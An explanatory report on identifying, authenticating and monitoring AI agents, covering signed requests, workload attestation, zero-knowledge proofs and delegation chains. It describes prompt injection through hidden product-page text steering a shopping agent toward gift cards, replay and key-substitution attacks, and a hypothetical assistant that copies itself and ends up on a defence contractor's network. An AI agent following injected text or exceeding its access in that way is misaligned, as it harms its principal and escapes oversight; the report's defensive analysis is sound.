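# Know-your-agent identity: how AI agents are identified, monitored and scored for trust

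## What it means to know an agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a person or organisation, through tools such as a web browser or payment service. "Know your agent" (KYA) is the practice of establishing which agent is acting, who is responsible for it, what it may do and whether it behaves as expected. The name comes from "know your customer", the rules that require banks to check who their clients are. People working on this problem have proposed four methods: signed credentials, fingerprints (patterns in behaviour that reveal which agent or model is present), behavioural baselines for detecting changes, and trust scores used to expand or restrict an agent's permissions.

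### One order, four questions

A customer tells a shopping agent to buy a pair of running shoes for at most 150 dollars. The agent searches, picks a pair and sends an order to an online shop. The shop has never dealt with this customer and sees only a request sent over the internet. Before accepting the order, it would want answers to four questions.

1. Which software is this? The order might come from a well-known agent, from a fraudster's program that uses the same name, or from a person at a keyboard.
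2. Who answers for it? If the payment fails, or the customer denies having ordered anything, the shop needs a person or a company to turn to.
3. What may it do? The customer asked for shoes and set a limit of 150 dollars. The shop knows neither fact unless someone passes it on.
4. Is it acting as expected? If an agent that normally buys one item at a time suddenly orders forty gift cards, something may have gone wrong even though the software and its permissions are unchanged.

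A lawsuit shows how easily people argue past each other when they mix up these questions. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, a commentary by Chaffer, a law student at McGill University, sets out both positions. Amazon alleged that Comet identified itself as the ordinary Google Chrome browser and so appeared to be a human customer. Perplexity replied that Comet was the user's authorised representative. Amazon's allegation concerns the first question and Perplexity's reply concerns the second and third, so both could be true. Chaffer suggests that the customer's delegation should determine whom an agent acts for, and the platform's permission should determine where it may act. On that view, the shop's third question has two parts, because the customer and the shop each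 set limits.

### What "the same agent" can mean

Several parties and pieces of software are involved in the order. The customer is the principal, the one the agent acts for. The company that runs the shopping service is the operator. It rents a model from an AI developer and runs it inside a harness, the code that provides the model's tools, instructions and memory and handles retries. For each job the operator starts an instance, a running copy of the agent, and thousands of instances may share the same model and harness.

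Suppose a second order reaches the shop a week later. Whether it comes from the same agent depends on what "agent" means. If it means the model, the agent may be the same even when the order comes from a rival service, because both services may rent the same model. If it means the harness, the agent is the same even if the operator swapped the model overnight, though it may now behave quite differently. The instance is almost certainly new, since the copy that bought the shoes stopped running when it finished. The operator can remain the same company after rewriting all of its software, and the principal remains the same person after switching to a competing operator. A shop that wants to bar a fraudulent customer needs to recognise the principal, while a shop dealing with a faulty software release needs to recognise the model or the harness.

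Papers differ on what counts as one agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the instance, roughly one chat session, because two sessions with the same system can diverge through different instructions, a hijacking or a malfunction. Under this definition, regenerating an answer creates a new instance, but a saved session that a user reloads should keep its old ID. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, uses the deployment instead, defined by the model and its version, the harness, the list of tools, the credentials, the hosting environment, the accountable owner and the time at which all this was in force. It argues that an agent with read-only access in a test environment and the same product with live credentials are different risks, whatever the vendor calls them.

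The boundary gets harder to draw once agents start other agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and calls in smaller models from another company. They end up using a defence contractor's network. Months later the smaller models no longer exist, and nobody can establish which piece of software decided to use that network. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human who may be answerable for it, from "thick" identity, which sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law could penalise the right one. The shop selling the shoes mainly needs thin identity. The case for thick identity also depends on the more contested claim that sanctions would steer AI systems much as they steer people.

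### Checking a name, a permission and a record

Security engineers distinguish four steps that everyday talk about "identity" combines. Identification establishes which agent the sender of a request claims to be. Authentication checks that claim against proof, such as a signature that only the holder of a secret key could have made. Authorisation determines whether the agent may take a particular action. Attribution links a completed action to an agent and to someone accountable for it.

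The shoe order can fail at any of these steps. A fraudster can copy the agent's name into a request, so an unchecked name proves very little. Authentication would expose the fraudster, but it would let through the real agent ordering shoes for 300 dollars. To catch that, the shop needs to check authorisation and know about the spending limit. If the customer disputes the charge a month later, the shop needs records that a bank will accept without taking the shop's word for them. Sharif's Internet-Draft (a working document for possible internet standards) separately requires that someone independent be able to verify the evidence of what the agent did.

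An agent can pass all of these checks at the time of the order and still serve an attacker. A product page may contain hidden text that the model takes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent is still genuine, its credential is valid and the order may even fall under 150 dollars. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, found the same gap in every authentication mechanism it examined. The mechanisms verify the token or certificate, but not the model, its instructions or the purpose of its next action. Only the fourth question, about behaviour, gives the shop a chance of noticing the attack.

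### From know-your-customer to know-your-agent

The banking rules behind the name tie financial transactions to identifiable people so that authorities can detect money laundering and fraud. Arbel and colleagues cite the United States statute and regulation on customer identification as the model for thin identity. They note that the comparison weakens because starting a new copy of an AI system is far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

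Proposals for identifying agents grew instead out of work on AI safety and oversight. *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer, along with an "agent card" of further information. Five months later, Chan and his co-authors worked out a fuller scheme, which they compared to aviation, where an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance and incident history. Their ID combines an identifier (a unique string for one instance) with attributes (any information about that instance). They suggested that the company running the system start with three attributes: the system's published documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. In one of their scenarios, an agent starts several others to make scam phone calls, and police follow the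 linked IDs back to the person who started the first agent.

Chan and colleagues called such an ID verifiable if it could withstand three attacks: someone alters it in transit, forges one in another company's name, or attaches a real ID to a different instance. The information in a verifiable ID may still be wrong. They noted that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the original. They recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and thought that services should stay open to agents without IDs.

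In 2025 Chaffer borrowed from the language of banking to frame the problem as "Know Your Agent" (KYA). His short policy proposal for Canada would give every agent a verifiable digital identity, track its behaviour and write rules into its code. His Harvard commentary lists the minimum parts: credentials that distinguish one agent from another, a link to the principal, the purposes and limits of the delegation, and records for checking afterwards whether the agent kept to its mandate. These closely match the shop's four questions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) adds recourse, meaning who can pause the agent, revoke its authority or dispute what it did, and warns against treating KYA as customer checks for software. A bank's client is still the same person a year after opening an account, but an agent may have a new model, new tools and a new supplier by then, so a single check at the start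 becomes outdated.

By January 2026 the term was in commercial use. Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) reported that a trade publication was describing a "KYA Moment", meaning a layer of trust that lets shops and card networks make sense of purchases by software. Products since then address different parts of the problem, and Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls* describes three. BioCatch sells banks a tool that looks for signs of an agent in a customer's session, to establish whether an agent is present before any of the shop's four questions arise. Okta and TrueFoundry handle permissions by replacing broad, long-lived access keys with short-lived ones for a single task. LexisNexis Risk Solutions uses the KYA name for a service intended to check whom an agent acts for, whether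 it has authority and whether its behaviour fits that authority. The company, which has a product to sell, also reports from its own data that agent traffic grew more than 750 percent in the first half of 2026, but without a starting level that percentage gives little idea of how much traffic there is.

### Identity as a match, and why reliability is something else

Otsuka and his co-authors include the fourth question in their definition of identity. They define an agent's identity as a continuing relationship between what someone declares the agent to be and what others observe it doing, together with the degree of confidence that the two match. They describe three layers. The declaration layer holds the agent's claimed identity, its principal and the scope of its authority. The observation layer records the calls it makes, the tools it uses and the agents to which it passes work. The confidence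 layer estimates the probability that the declaration and the observations match, and updates it as evidence comes in. For the shop, the declaration would be "shopping agent of this company, buying shoes for this customer, up to 150 dollars", and the forty gift cards would lower the confidence well before anyone revoked a credential.

The definition captures something that a valid-or-revoked credential misses. But it is a frame for research, and Otsuka and colleagues give no formula for the confidence and no test of it. It also doesn't distinguish between two faults, since confidence would fall whether an impostor was using the agent's name or the real agent had received a bad update. The shop should block an impostor and have the stolen credential revoked, but it should restrict the real agent and tell its operator. A patient impostor that buys one pair of shoes at a time might not lower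 the confidence at all.

Hsu and colleagues separate an agent's identity from its reliability. A credential establishes who is acting and with what authority, while a separate "reliability profile" makes a claim that tests can refute, namely that the deployment stays within bounds at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated field of work, for listed actions and under listed controls. Their example is a bank's agent for sorting out payments that have gone wrong. It may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but it may not move money. The agent's credential refers to the profile, so the payments platform can check which deployment is calling and what it is cleared to do. When the vendor ships a new version of the model, the bank suspends the profile until it has repeated the tests. During the suspension, the bank still knows whose agent it is but no longer has evidence about how it will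 behave. The scheme is still unproven, and its first milestone is for two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same words.

### Reading the error figures

Researchers who build detectors for agents report results in a few standard measures, most of which are calculated from four counts. Suppose the shop tests a detector on 1,000 past orders whose true senders it knows. The real shopping agent sent 900, and impostors using its name sent 100.

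| | Detector raised an alarm | Detector let it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Real agent | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were right, 80 out of 120, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of impostors that the detector caught, 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. A detector can improve one while worsening the other. For example, raising an alarm on every order gives perfect recall but very low precision. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.73, and it is low if either of the two is low. With many candidate agents, researchers often compute F1 for each one and average the results. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine orders that set off an alarm, 40 out of 900, or 4.4 percent. Accuracy, the share of all orders that the detector judged correctly, is 94 percent, but a detector that never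 raised an alarm would still score 90 percent.

Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and the shop chooses the threshold for an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen impostor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine order, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even with a high AUROC, a threshold that catches enough impostors may produce too many false alarms for the shop.

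Precision also depends on how common impostors are, and test sets often contain a far higher share of them than real traffic does. If the same detector checks 100,000 orders, 100 of them from impostors, it still catches 80 of those but also wrongly flags 4,440 of the 99,900 genuine orders, or about 4.4 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are then correct, even though its recall and false-alarm rate are unchanged.

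### What kinds of evidence there are

Much of the writing on agent identity consists of protocol designs, such as Chan's IDs or Sharif's draft. A design can show that a mechanism would work if the parties follow it and keep their keys safe, but not whether they will. In controlled experiments, researchers know which agent produced each session, so they can count results like those in the table. These results hold for the agents, websites and tasks tested. Adversarial tests add someone who tries to fool the system. One successful attack refutes a claim that the system is secure, but many failed attacks don't prove the claim, because another attacker might succeed.

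Theory and simulation show what follows from assumptions, for example about how easily a dishonest agent can return under a new name, and their results are only as reliable as those assumptions. Measurement of deployed systems shows what agents do on real networks, but researchers can seldom be sure who was behind each request. Surveys record what people report. In one cited by BioCatch, 80 percent of banking leaders said they had encountered attacks involving AI agents, a figure that depends on how well their banks can recognise an agent. Incident reports can trace one failure in detail and prove that it is possible, but they don't give a failure rate because they leave out the transactions that went well.

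## How a signature shows which software sent a request

The shop first wanted to know which software had sent the shoe order. Engineers use digital signatures to show this, and most of the evidence for these signatures comes from protocol specifications.

### Public and private keys

Requests from browsers and agents usually carry a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the program, but anyone can put any name there. A shop can also compare the sender's internet address with a published list, but many agents run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses belong to the cloud company and pass from one customer to the next. A password shared with the shop would be harder to fake, but the agent would need a separate arrangement with every shop, and anyone who stole the password from a shop could pose as the agent there.

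A digital signature avoids the shared secret. The agent's operator generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it gives to everyone. The agent computes the signature as Sign(private key, message), and the shop computes Verify(public key, message, signature), which returns yes or no. If someone alters a single character of the message, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, or to make a passing signature without it, so the shop can check the agent's signatures but can't produce them. If the shop later shows a signed order to a bank, the bank has reason to believe that the shop didn't write it.

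A fraudster can generate a key pair and sign a request correctly too, so the shop also needs to know whose public key it is using.

### The shoe order under Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth ties the key to a web address. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is drafting it. The group's charter, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), describes bots proving that they belong to a particular company, developer or product, such as a search engine. On 1 September 2026 the group adopted its current text, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google. The work is late. The group's milestones, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* (2025), set 30 April 2026 as the date for sending a finished authentication standard to the IETF's steering group. Details may still change, and the draft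 expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

Suppose the shopping service owns the domain shopper.example. It publishes its public key in a file called the key directory, at a fixed location on that domain. When the agent places an order, it signs a list of facts about the request. For an order sent at 10:00, the list might look like this:

| What the agent signs | In the shoe order | Required by the draft |
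|---|---|---|
| Domain of the shop, or the full web address | shop.example | Yes |
| Address of the key directory | shopper.example | Yes |
| Times of signing and expiry | 10:00 and 10:05 | Yes |
| ID of the key | A short value computed from the public key | Yes |
| Name of the protocol | web-bot-auth | Yes |
| Type of request and page | "Submit", to the ordering page | No |
| Digest of the contents | A short value computed from the text of the order | No |
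| One-time value | A random string | No |

The shop reads the directory's address, fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and looks for the key with the matching ID. The connection confirms that the directory came from shopper.example. If the signature is valid for that key and hasn't expired, the shop can treat the address as the sender's verified name. The shop keeps a copy of the directory so it doesn't have to fetch it for every request.

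The shop has to look up keys by address and ID together. If it used the ID alone, a fraudster could first send a properly signed request from his own domain, so that the shop stored his key, and then use the same key to sign a second request that named shopper.example as its directory. The shop would find his key in its store, accept the signature and credit the order to the shopping service. The service couldn't detect this or stop it by changing its keys, because the shop would never fetch the service's directory.

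Someone who can't forge a signature may still carry out a replay attack, which means copying a signature, for example from a server log or from a company that relays traffic for the shop, and sending it again. The expiry time limits how long the copy works. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours, and their sample request allows about three hours. Until the signature expires, the damage depends on what it covers. The most specific required detail about the request may be the shop's domain, so someone could copy a minimal signature from a search for running shoes and attach it to an order for forty gift cards. If an order's signature also covers the type of request and the page, a copy works only on the ordering page. If it covers the digest too, the copy is valid only for the same pair of shoes at the same price. The draft leaves the digest optional because most automated requests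 only fetch pages, and computing a digest would slow down agents that send large files. A shop that takes orders can refuse a minimal signature and ask for one that covers more.

Even if a signature covers the whole order, a thief who copies the order could submit it again. A shop can prevent this by refusing any one-time value, or nonce, that it has seen before. Meunier and Major let each shop decide whether to do so. If a large shop's servers don't check and record each value in a single step, two copies of an order could reach different servers at the same moment and both be accepted. If the record of used values is unavailable, a valid signature doesn't show that the request is new.

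When the checks pass, the shop knows that someone holding a key published at shopper.example signed the listed items. It doesn't know who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the customer authorised the order. Proving the customer's authorisation takes a separate credential. The shop can recognise a service it dealt with last week by its address, even if the service has changed its keys. A service with a bad record can switch to a new address, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent that. They designed the protocol for honest senders who want shops to recognise them.

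The draft also distinguishes an invalid signature from one that the shop can't check, perhaps because the directory is offline. The shop should treat a request with an uncheckable signature as unverified and rely on its other checks. It can't infer anything about a sender's intentions from the lack of a signature. Maynard gives an example in *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, a post for the web security company Akamai. OpenAI's Dots agent signs its requests when it runs in the cloud but not when it works through the customer's own computer, and OpenAI tells customers to try their computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. The same agent may therefore send both signed and unsigned requests for the same customer.

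### Telling programs apart inside a company

A domain name may be enough for the shop, but an operator that runs thousands of copies of the agent needs to tell them apart. If one copy starts ordering gift cards, the operator needs to find and stop it. Engineers call each running program a workload, and many companies identify workloads through SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), an open standard. When a workload starts, it requests a credential from an issuing service. The service checks properties of the workload, such as where it is running, and then issues a short-lived credential. Otsuka and colleagues point out that this distinguishes thousands of copies with the same configuration without anyone having to enrol each one by hand.

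The credential is either an X.509 certificate or a JSON Web Token (JWT). An X.509 certificate is a statement, signed by the issuer, that a public key belongs to a particular workload. The workload then has to prove that it holds the matching private key. A JWT is also signed, but the workload only has to present it. Someone who copies a token can therefore often use it until it expires, which is a reason to give tokens a short lifetime.

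Amazon Web Services (AWS) added identities of this kind in late 2026. A program on AWS gets its permissions by taking on a role, and several agents may share one. If one of them deletes a customer's file, the customer can't tell from the role alone which agent did it. At its annual conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which is meant to give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines*. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview that distinguishes agents under the same role. AWS assigns each agent an identity based on evidence from the AWS service that hosts it. The customer can use the identity in access rules and find it in the activity log. A token lasts at most one hour, and a certificate lasts 12 hours unless an administrator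 shortens it, to as little as one hour, according to the Taiwanese news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026).

### What attestation adds

Any program that obtains a private key can sign with it. Attestation adds evidence about the program. The platform running the program signs a statement about it, and the issuer checks that statement against what it expects before issuing a credential. A copy of the shopping agent on a fraudster's laptop would not get a credential, even if its code were identical.

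How much a signature proves depends on what the platform examines. According to 林, AWS compares the program's running environment with a template. A stricter scheme would also compare a hash of the code, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. Under either scheme, the issuer checks the program when it grants the credential, so the check doesn't cover what happens afterwards, such as the agent reading a malicious web page.

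The relying party also has to trust the platform. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) quotes Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout, who thinks customers need independent ways to test the controls when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agent and the security. She also doubts that the industry has worked out how to govern agents spread across several clouds.

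An engineer's own laptop may have no hosting service to vouch for which software sent a request. Steele (2026) examines how a company could distinguish an engineer's actions on AWS from those of a coding agent on the same machine in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*. Detecting the agent is fairly easy because tools such as Claude Code and Codex leave a session number where the programs they start can read it. A recent AWS feature can carry that information into the activity log. But the laptop must first prove the information to a remote identity service, and the session number alone isn't proof because any program on the laptop could set the same value.

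### BAID and proof of the code that ran

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes BAID, a system meant to replace trust in the platform with a mathematical proof. The program serves as the agent's identity. The owner computes a commitment to the program, which works like a hash of its code, and records it on a public blockchain together with a hash of the agent's settings and the owner's ID.

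The agent then runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that executes a program and produces a proof of what it did. For a program P with the registered commitment C, the proof establishes two things:

P(public input, private input) = output, and Commit(P) = C.

The shop can check the proof without rerunning the program or seeing the private input. If a thief replaces P with another program, the commitment no longer equals C, and the thief can't build a proof that passes. A stolen key alone is then not enough to pose as the agent.

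BAID produces these proofs in sequence. The first covers a comparison of the owner's face with a stored template, and the second shows that the agent's settings match the blockchain record. BAID then produces one proof for each turn, in which the agent takes an input, consults a language model and uses a tool. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder a step, such as a payment approval. Lin and colleagues timed a prototype on an ordinary development computer with an Apple M1 chip.

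| Step | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Agent's settings | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The program ran in less than 20 milliseconds at each step, so nearly all the time went on the proofs. The two initial checks took 46 seconds, and the three turns after them took about 116 seconds. At the same rate, a shopping trip of thirty turns would take about 20 minutes, although faster hardware would shorten that. The shop's share of the work is small, but the proof grows by about 250 KB with every step. An appendix to the paper gives a constant size of 150 to 250 KB however long the session, which contradicts the paper's own measurements.

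Lin and colleagues argue that their design is secure, but they didn't test this by attacking the prototype. They assume an attacker who may control the computer on which the agent runs, and the design has weak points against such an attacker. The language model runs elsewhere, outside the proof, so BAID tries to show that the model's answers are genuine by proving that they arrived over a valid encrypted connection to the model provider. But in an ordinary encrypted connection both ends hold the keys that protect the data, so the agent's computer could encrypt an invented answer and pass it off as the provider's. Systems built to prove where data came from usually involve a third party that holds part of the key or observes the traffic, and the paper doesn't describe one. The proof for the face check also leaves a gap, because it covers the comparison of two sets of numbers but not the camera.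 An attacker who can read the stored template could therefore submit it as the new photograph.

### Four orders with valid signatures

If a thief copies the private key of shopper.example, every order the thief signs will verify. Web Bot Auth has no way to warn shops about a stolen key. The service can only remove the key from its directory and wait for shops to refresh their copies, which the draft's sample directory lets them keep for a day. If the directory then goes offline, the stolen key may work for longer, since Meunier and Major don't allow a shop to discard its copy just because it can't reach the directory. Credentials that expire within an hour would limit the damage, unless the thief controls the operator's machine and can request new ones. Keeping the private key in a chip that signs but never releases the key would prevent copying. A sound proof of execution would also help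 by exposing a thief who ran different code.

When many instances share one key, a shop can rightly trust a valid signature but can't tell the instances or their customers apart. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers that see only the intermediary, not the user. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells its example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. A bank notices one client guessing passwords, but it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Meunier and Major advise separate keys for agents that an operator wants to distinguish. Workload identities would let the operator trace the instance, provided it kept records and was willing to share them. A key for each instance wouldn't let the bank bar the client, who could return with a new instance,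 so the bank needs a label that stays with the account. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that websites can now act against one account behind a shared agent using a "Hashed User ID". The reliability of such a label depends on how carefully the operator assigns it.

The operator may also replace the model, perhaps legitimately. The signature would still verify, because the key belongs to the service. Workload attestation may miss the change too, because the harness often calls the model over the internet and runs in the same container as before. BAID would catch a change in the harness. It would also catch a new model name if the name were part of the registered settings, but it wouldn't catch a provider that quietly put a different model behind the same address. To detect that, the company that hosts the model would have to attest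 to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or the shop would have to test for a replaced model. Attested weights would show the shop that the model had changed, but not whether the new one was worse at buying shoes.

None of these measures stops prompt injection. If hidden text on a product page gets the agent to buy gift cards, the signature still verifies, the workload is the right one and the attestation is accurate. BAID's proof would also pass, because the registered program did run correctly on the page it received. Lin and colleagues claim that checking the owner's face prevents "command injection attacks", but they mean another person giving the agent orders, and a face check does nothing about text in a web page. A limit enforced by a separate program would help, because it would apply regardless of what the model outputs. The operator's payment system could refuse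 gift cards, or ask the customer to confirm any purchase other than shoes. Monitoring might also catch an unusual order, though perhaps only after the agent has paid. The shop could refuse the gift cards too, but only if it had the customer's instructions in a form it could check.

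## How a credential shows whom an agent acts for

A delegation credential is a signed statement that the shop can check. It names the customer and the agent and lists what the agent may do. Many agents work without one and log in with the customer's own password, so the shop can't tell from its records which of them acted. South (2025) calls this impersonation and argues for delegation instead in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in online.

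Suppose a customer in Britain asks the shopping agent to buy running gear for at most 200 pounds in total. The agent buys the shoes and passes the search for socks to another company's agent, with a limit of 50 pounds. When the second agent orders socks, the shop has to trace that agent's authority back through the shopping agent to the customer.

### Checking the chain

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three signed tokens. One describes the customer, another the agent, and a delegation token connects them. The last row of the table extends the pattern to the sock agent.

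| Token | Contents in this case | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's ID | The customer's account | The identity provider, such as Google, where the customer logs in |
| Shopping agent's ID | A unique identifier, with facts such as the agent's abilities and limits | The proposal names no signer, but the agent's owner controls its keys |
| Delegation to the shopping agent | References to both IDs; running gear; 200 pounds in total; expires at 18:00 | The customer |
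| Delegation to the sock agent | Reference to the delegation above; the sock agent's public key; socks; 50 pounds; expires at 15:00 | The shopping agent |

The shop can then check the whole chain.

1. It verifies the identity provider's signature on the customer's ID and the customer's signature on the first delegation.
2. It checks that the first delegation refers to these two IDs. The references are hashes, so nobody can attach the customer's permission to a different agent.
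3. It verifies the shopping agent's signature on the second delegation and compares the terms. Socks are running gear, 50 is less than 200, and 15:00 is before 18:00.
4. It has the sock agent prove that it holds the private key for its delegation, for example by signing the request.
5. It checks that nobody has revoked either delegation and that the order fits the narrowest terms.

Authority cannot grow along the chain because the shop applies every limit in it. The limits here are 200 and 50 pounds, so the effective limit is 50 pounds. Even if the sock agent signed a delegation of 500 pounds to a third agent, the shop would allow only 50.

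This rule doesn't control the total. The shopping agent could give five agents 50 pounds each, and each chain would pass the shop's checks even though together they allow 250 pounds. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving money at the moment of use. Before an order goes through, the system checks it against the limits for that order and for the total and sets the amount aside, all in a single step. It then issues a credential that works once. If two orders arrive together and the limit allows only one, the other fails. This needs a shared record of spending, which a chain of signatures doesn't provide.

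The customer's request will probably be looser than the terms in the table. South and colleagues propose having a language model translate it into formal rules for the customer to review. They recommend building on rules about resources, such as which accounts or websites the agent may use, because ordinary software can enforce these even after someone has tricked the model. A wish such as "socks that won't give me blisters" remains an instruction to the model. South and colleagues acknowledge that the customer may miss a mistake in the translation, and that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the rules more permissive.

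### Asking a server, or narrowing the token directly

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind permission screens, such as one where a traveller lets a calendar service read their airline bookings without giving it the airline password. In the sock purchase, an extension called token exchange lets the shopping agent present its token to an authorisation server and request a narrower one for the sock agent. The server signs a new token that names the customer in a field called "sub", for subject, and the sock agent in a field called "act", for actor. The shop can then log both who gave the authority and which agent used it.

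The shop has to verify only the server's signature, but it relies on the server to confirm that the customer agreed and that the new limit fits within the old one. South notes that the central server makes it easier to set policy and revoke access, but adds a delay to every hand-over. The approach works well inside one company, where every service already trusts the same server, but less well between two companies that share no server.

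Some newer token formats let an agent narrow a token without contacting anyone. South names two, Macaroons and Biscuits. A Macaroon uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a text into a short value from which nobody can practically recover the key. With a secret key K, the chain for the socks would be:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token number)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "running gear, at most 200 pounds")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "socks, at most 50 pounds")

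The shopping agent passes on the text and s₂, but keeps s₁. The sock agent can add a restriction by computing s₃, but it can't remove the 50-pound limit without s₁. Anyone who knows K can recompute the chain and apply each condition. Macaroons therefore suit a service that checks tokens it issued itself. Biscuits use public keys, so a shop can check them without knowing a secret.

The mathematics keeps the sock agent within its limit but doesn't show that the limit was sensible. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model may choose how much authority to pass on. If a malicious web page persuades the shopping agent to delegate the full 200 pounds, the chain is still valid.

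### Credentials without a central provider

A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder keeps and can show to anyone, much like a driving licence. The issuer needn't take part in each check. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder creates from a key pair without asking a central registrar. It points to a document listing the holder's public keys. The World Wide Web Consortium has published standards for both.

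*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines decentralized identifiers (DIDs) with credentials for agents that have never met. The party in charge of an agent records its DID on a blockchain with two public keys. One key controls changes to the record. The agent uses the other for everyday signing, so it never has to handle the first. Issuers then examine the agent before they sign credentials about it. They confirm its origin, look for a watermark in its text that shows which model wrote it, call the tools it claims to have, and run benchmark tests.

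When another agent wants to check these credentials, it sends a random number. The first agent signs a message containing the number and its credentials. The checking agent looks up the first agent's public key and verifies the signature, then confirms that the credentials belong to that agent, haven't expired and come from issuers on its own trusted list. It can also set a small task, such as summarising a text and computing the text's hash with a tool, to check that the agent is currently working. The two can also compare hashes of their conversation in case one of them has lost part of it.

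Xu and colleagues tested a prototype on an Ethereum test network. Across 100 registrations, recording an identity took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 on the main network. A complete check took about 13.5 seconds, including roughly 6.5 for authentication, which was mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The time stayed nearly the same when the number of pairs of agents running at once rose from one to 50. That is encouraging, but the paper opens with the problem of managing millions of agents, far more than it tested, and 13.5 seconds is a long time to add to a routine purchase. A shop could cut the time by about half by skipping the test task.

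The security proof assumes that issuers are honest. The prototype's issuer fills in a template and signs it, so the experiments don't show how well an issuer could detect a false claim. None of the credentials the paper describes in detail records a customer's spending limit. A shop using AgentDID would learn who controls the sock agent and what it can do, but would still need the two delegations. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a design that includes a delegation, which expires and ties an agent's DID to a responsible person.

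### What the payment schemes add

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as South describes it, records the customer's wishes in two signed "mandates". The intent mandate holds the general instruction, such as running gear for up to 200 pounds. The cart mandate covers a particular purchase, such as one pair of shoes at 95 pounds. The customer normally signs both, but for a task authorised in advance, the agent may produce the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets the customer's conditions exactly. Broad conditions can therefore permit a poor purchase, since "running gear for up to 200 pounds" would allow one very overpriced pair of socks.

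The other schemes cover different parts of a sale. *Provable Authority* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as authenticating agents to merchants, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, as a standard for the checkout. KYAPay, from the company Skyfire, is for an agent buying from a shop where its customer has no account. According to South, it extends know-your-customer checks to the agent, then puts the verified identity and the payment details into one token. The agent can then register and pay in a single step, but the new shop receives a verified identity as well as the payment.

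### Cancelling a delegation

If the customer cancels everything at 14:00 but the sock agent's delegation runs until 15:00, a shop that checks only signatures and expiry times will still accept an order at 14:30. South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem for tokens that agents narrow by themselves, because no central server tracks all the copies.

The shop could ask the issuer about every delegation before accepting an order. That nearly removes the delay, but the shop then depends on the issuer being online, and the issuer learns where the customer shops. A shorter lifetime also helps but requires more frequent renewals. South favours having issuers send out warnings, and points to the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a common format for such messages. These warnings reach only the shops that have joined. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a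 credential. If the sock agent may place only one order of at most 50 pounds, a delayed cancellation notice can't cost more than that.

Cancelling one link shouldn't always disable the sock agent, because it may also be working for other customers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that treats delegations as a network and cancels individual links. An agent keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to it.

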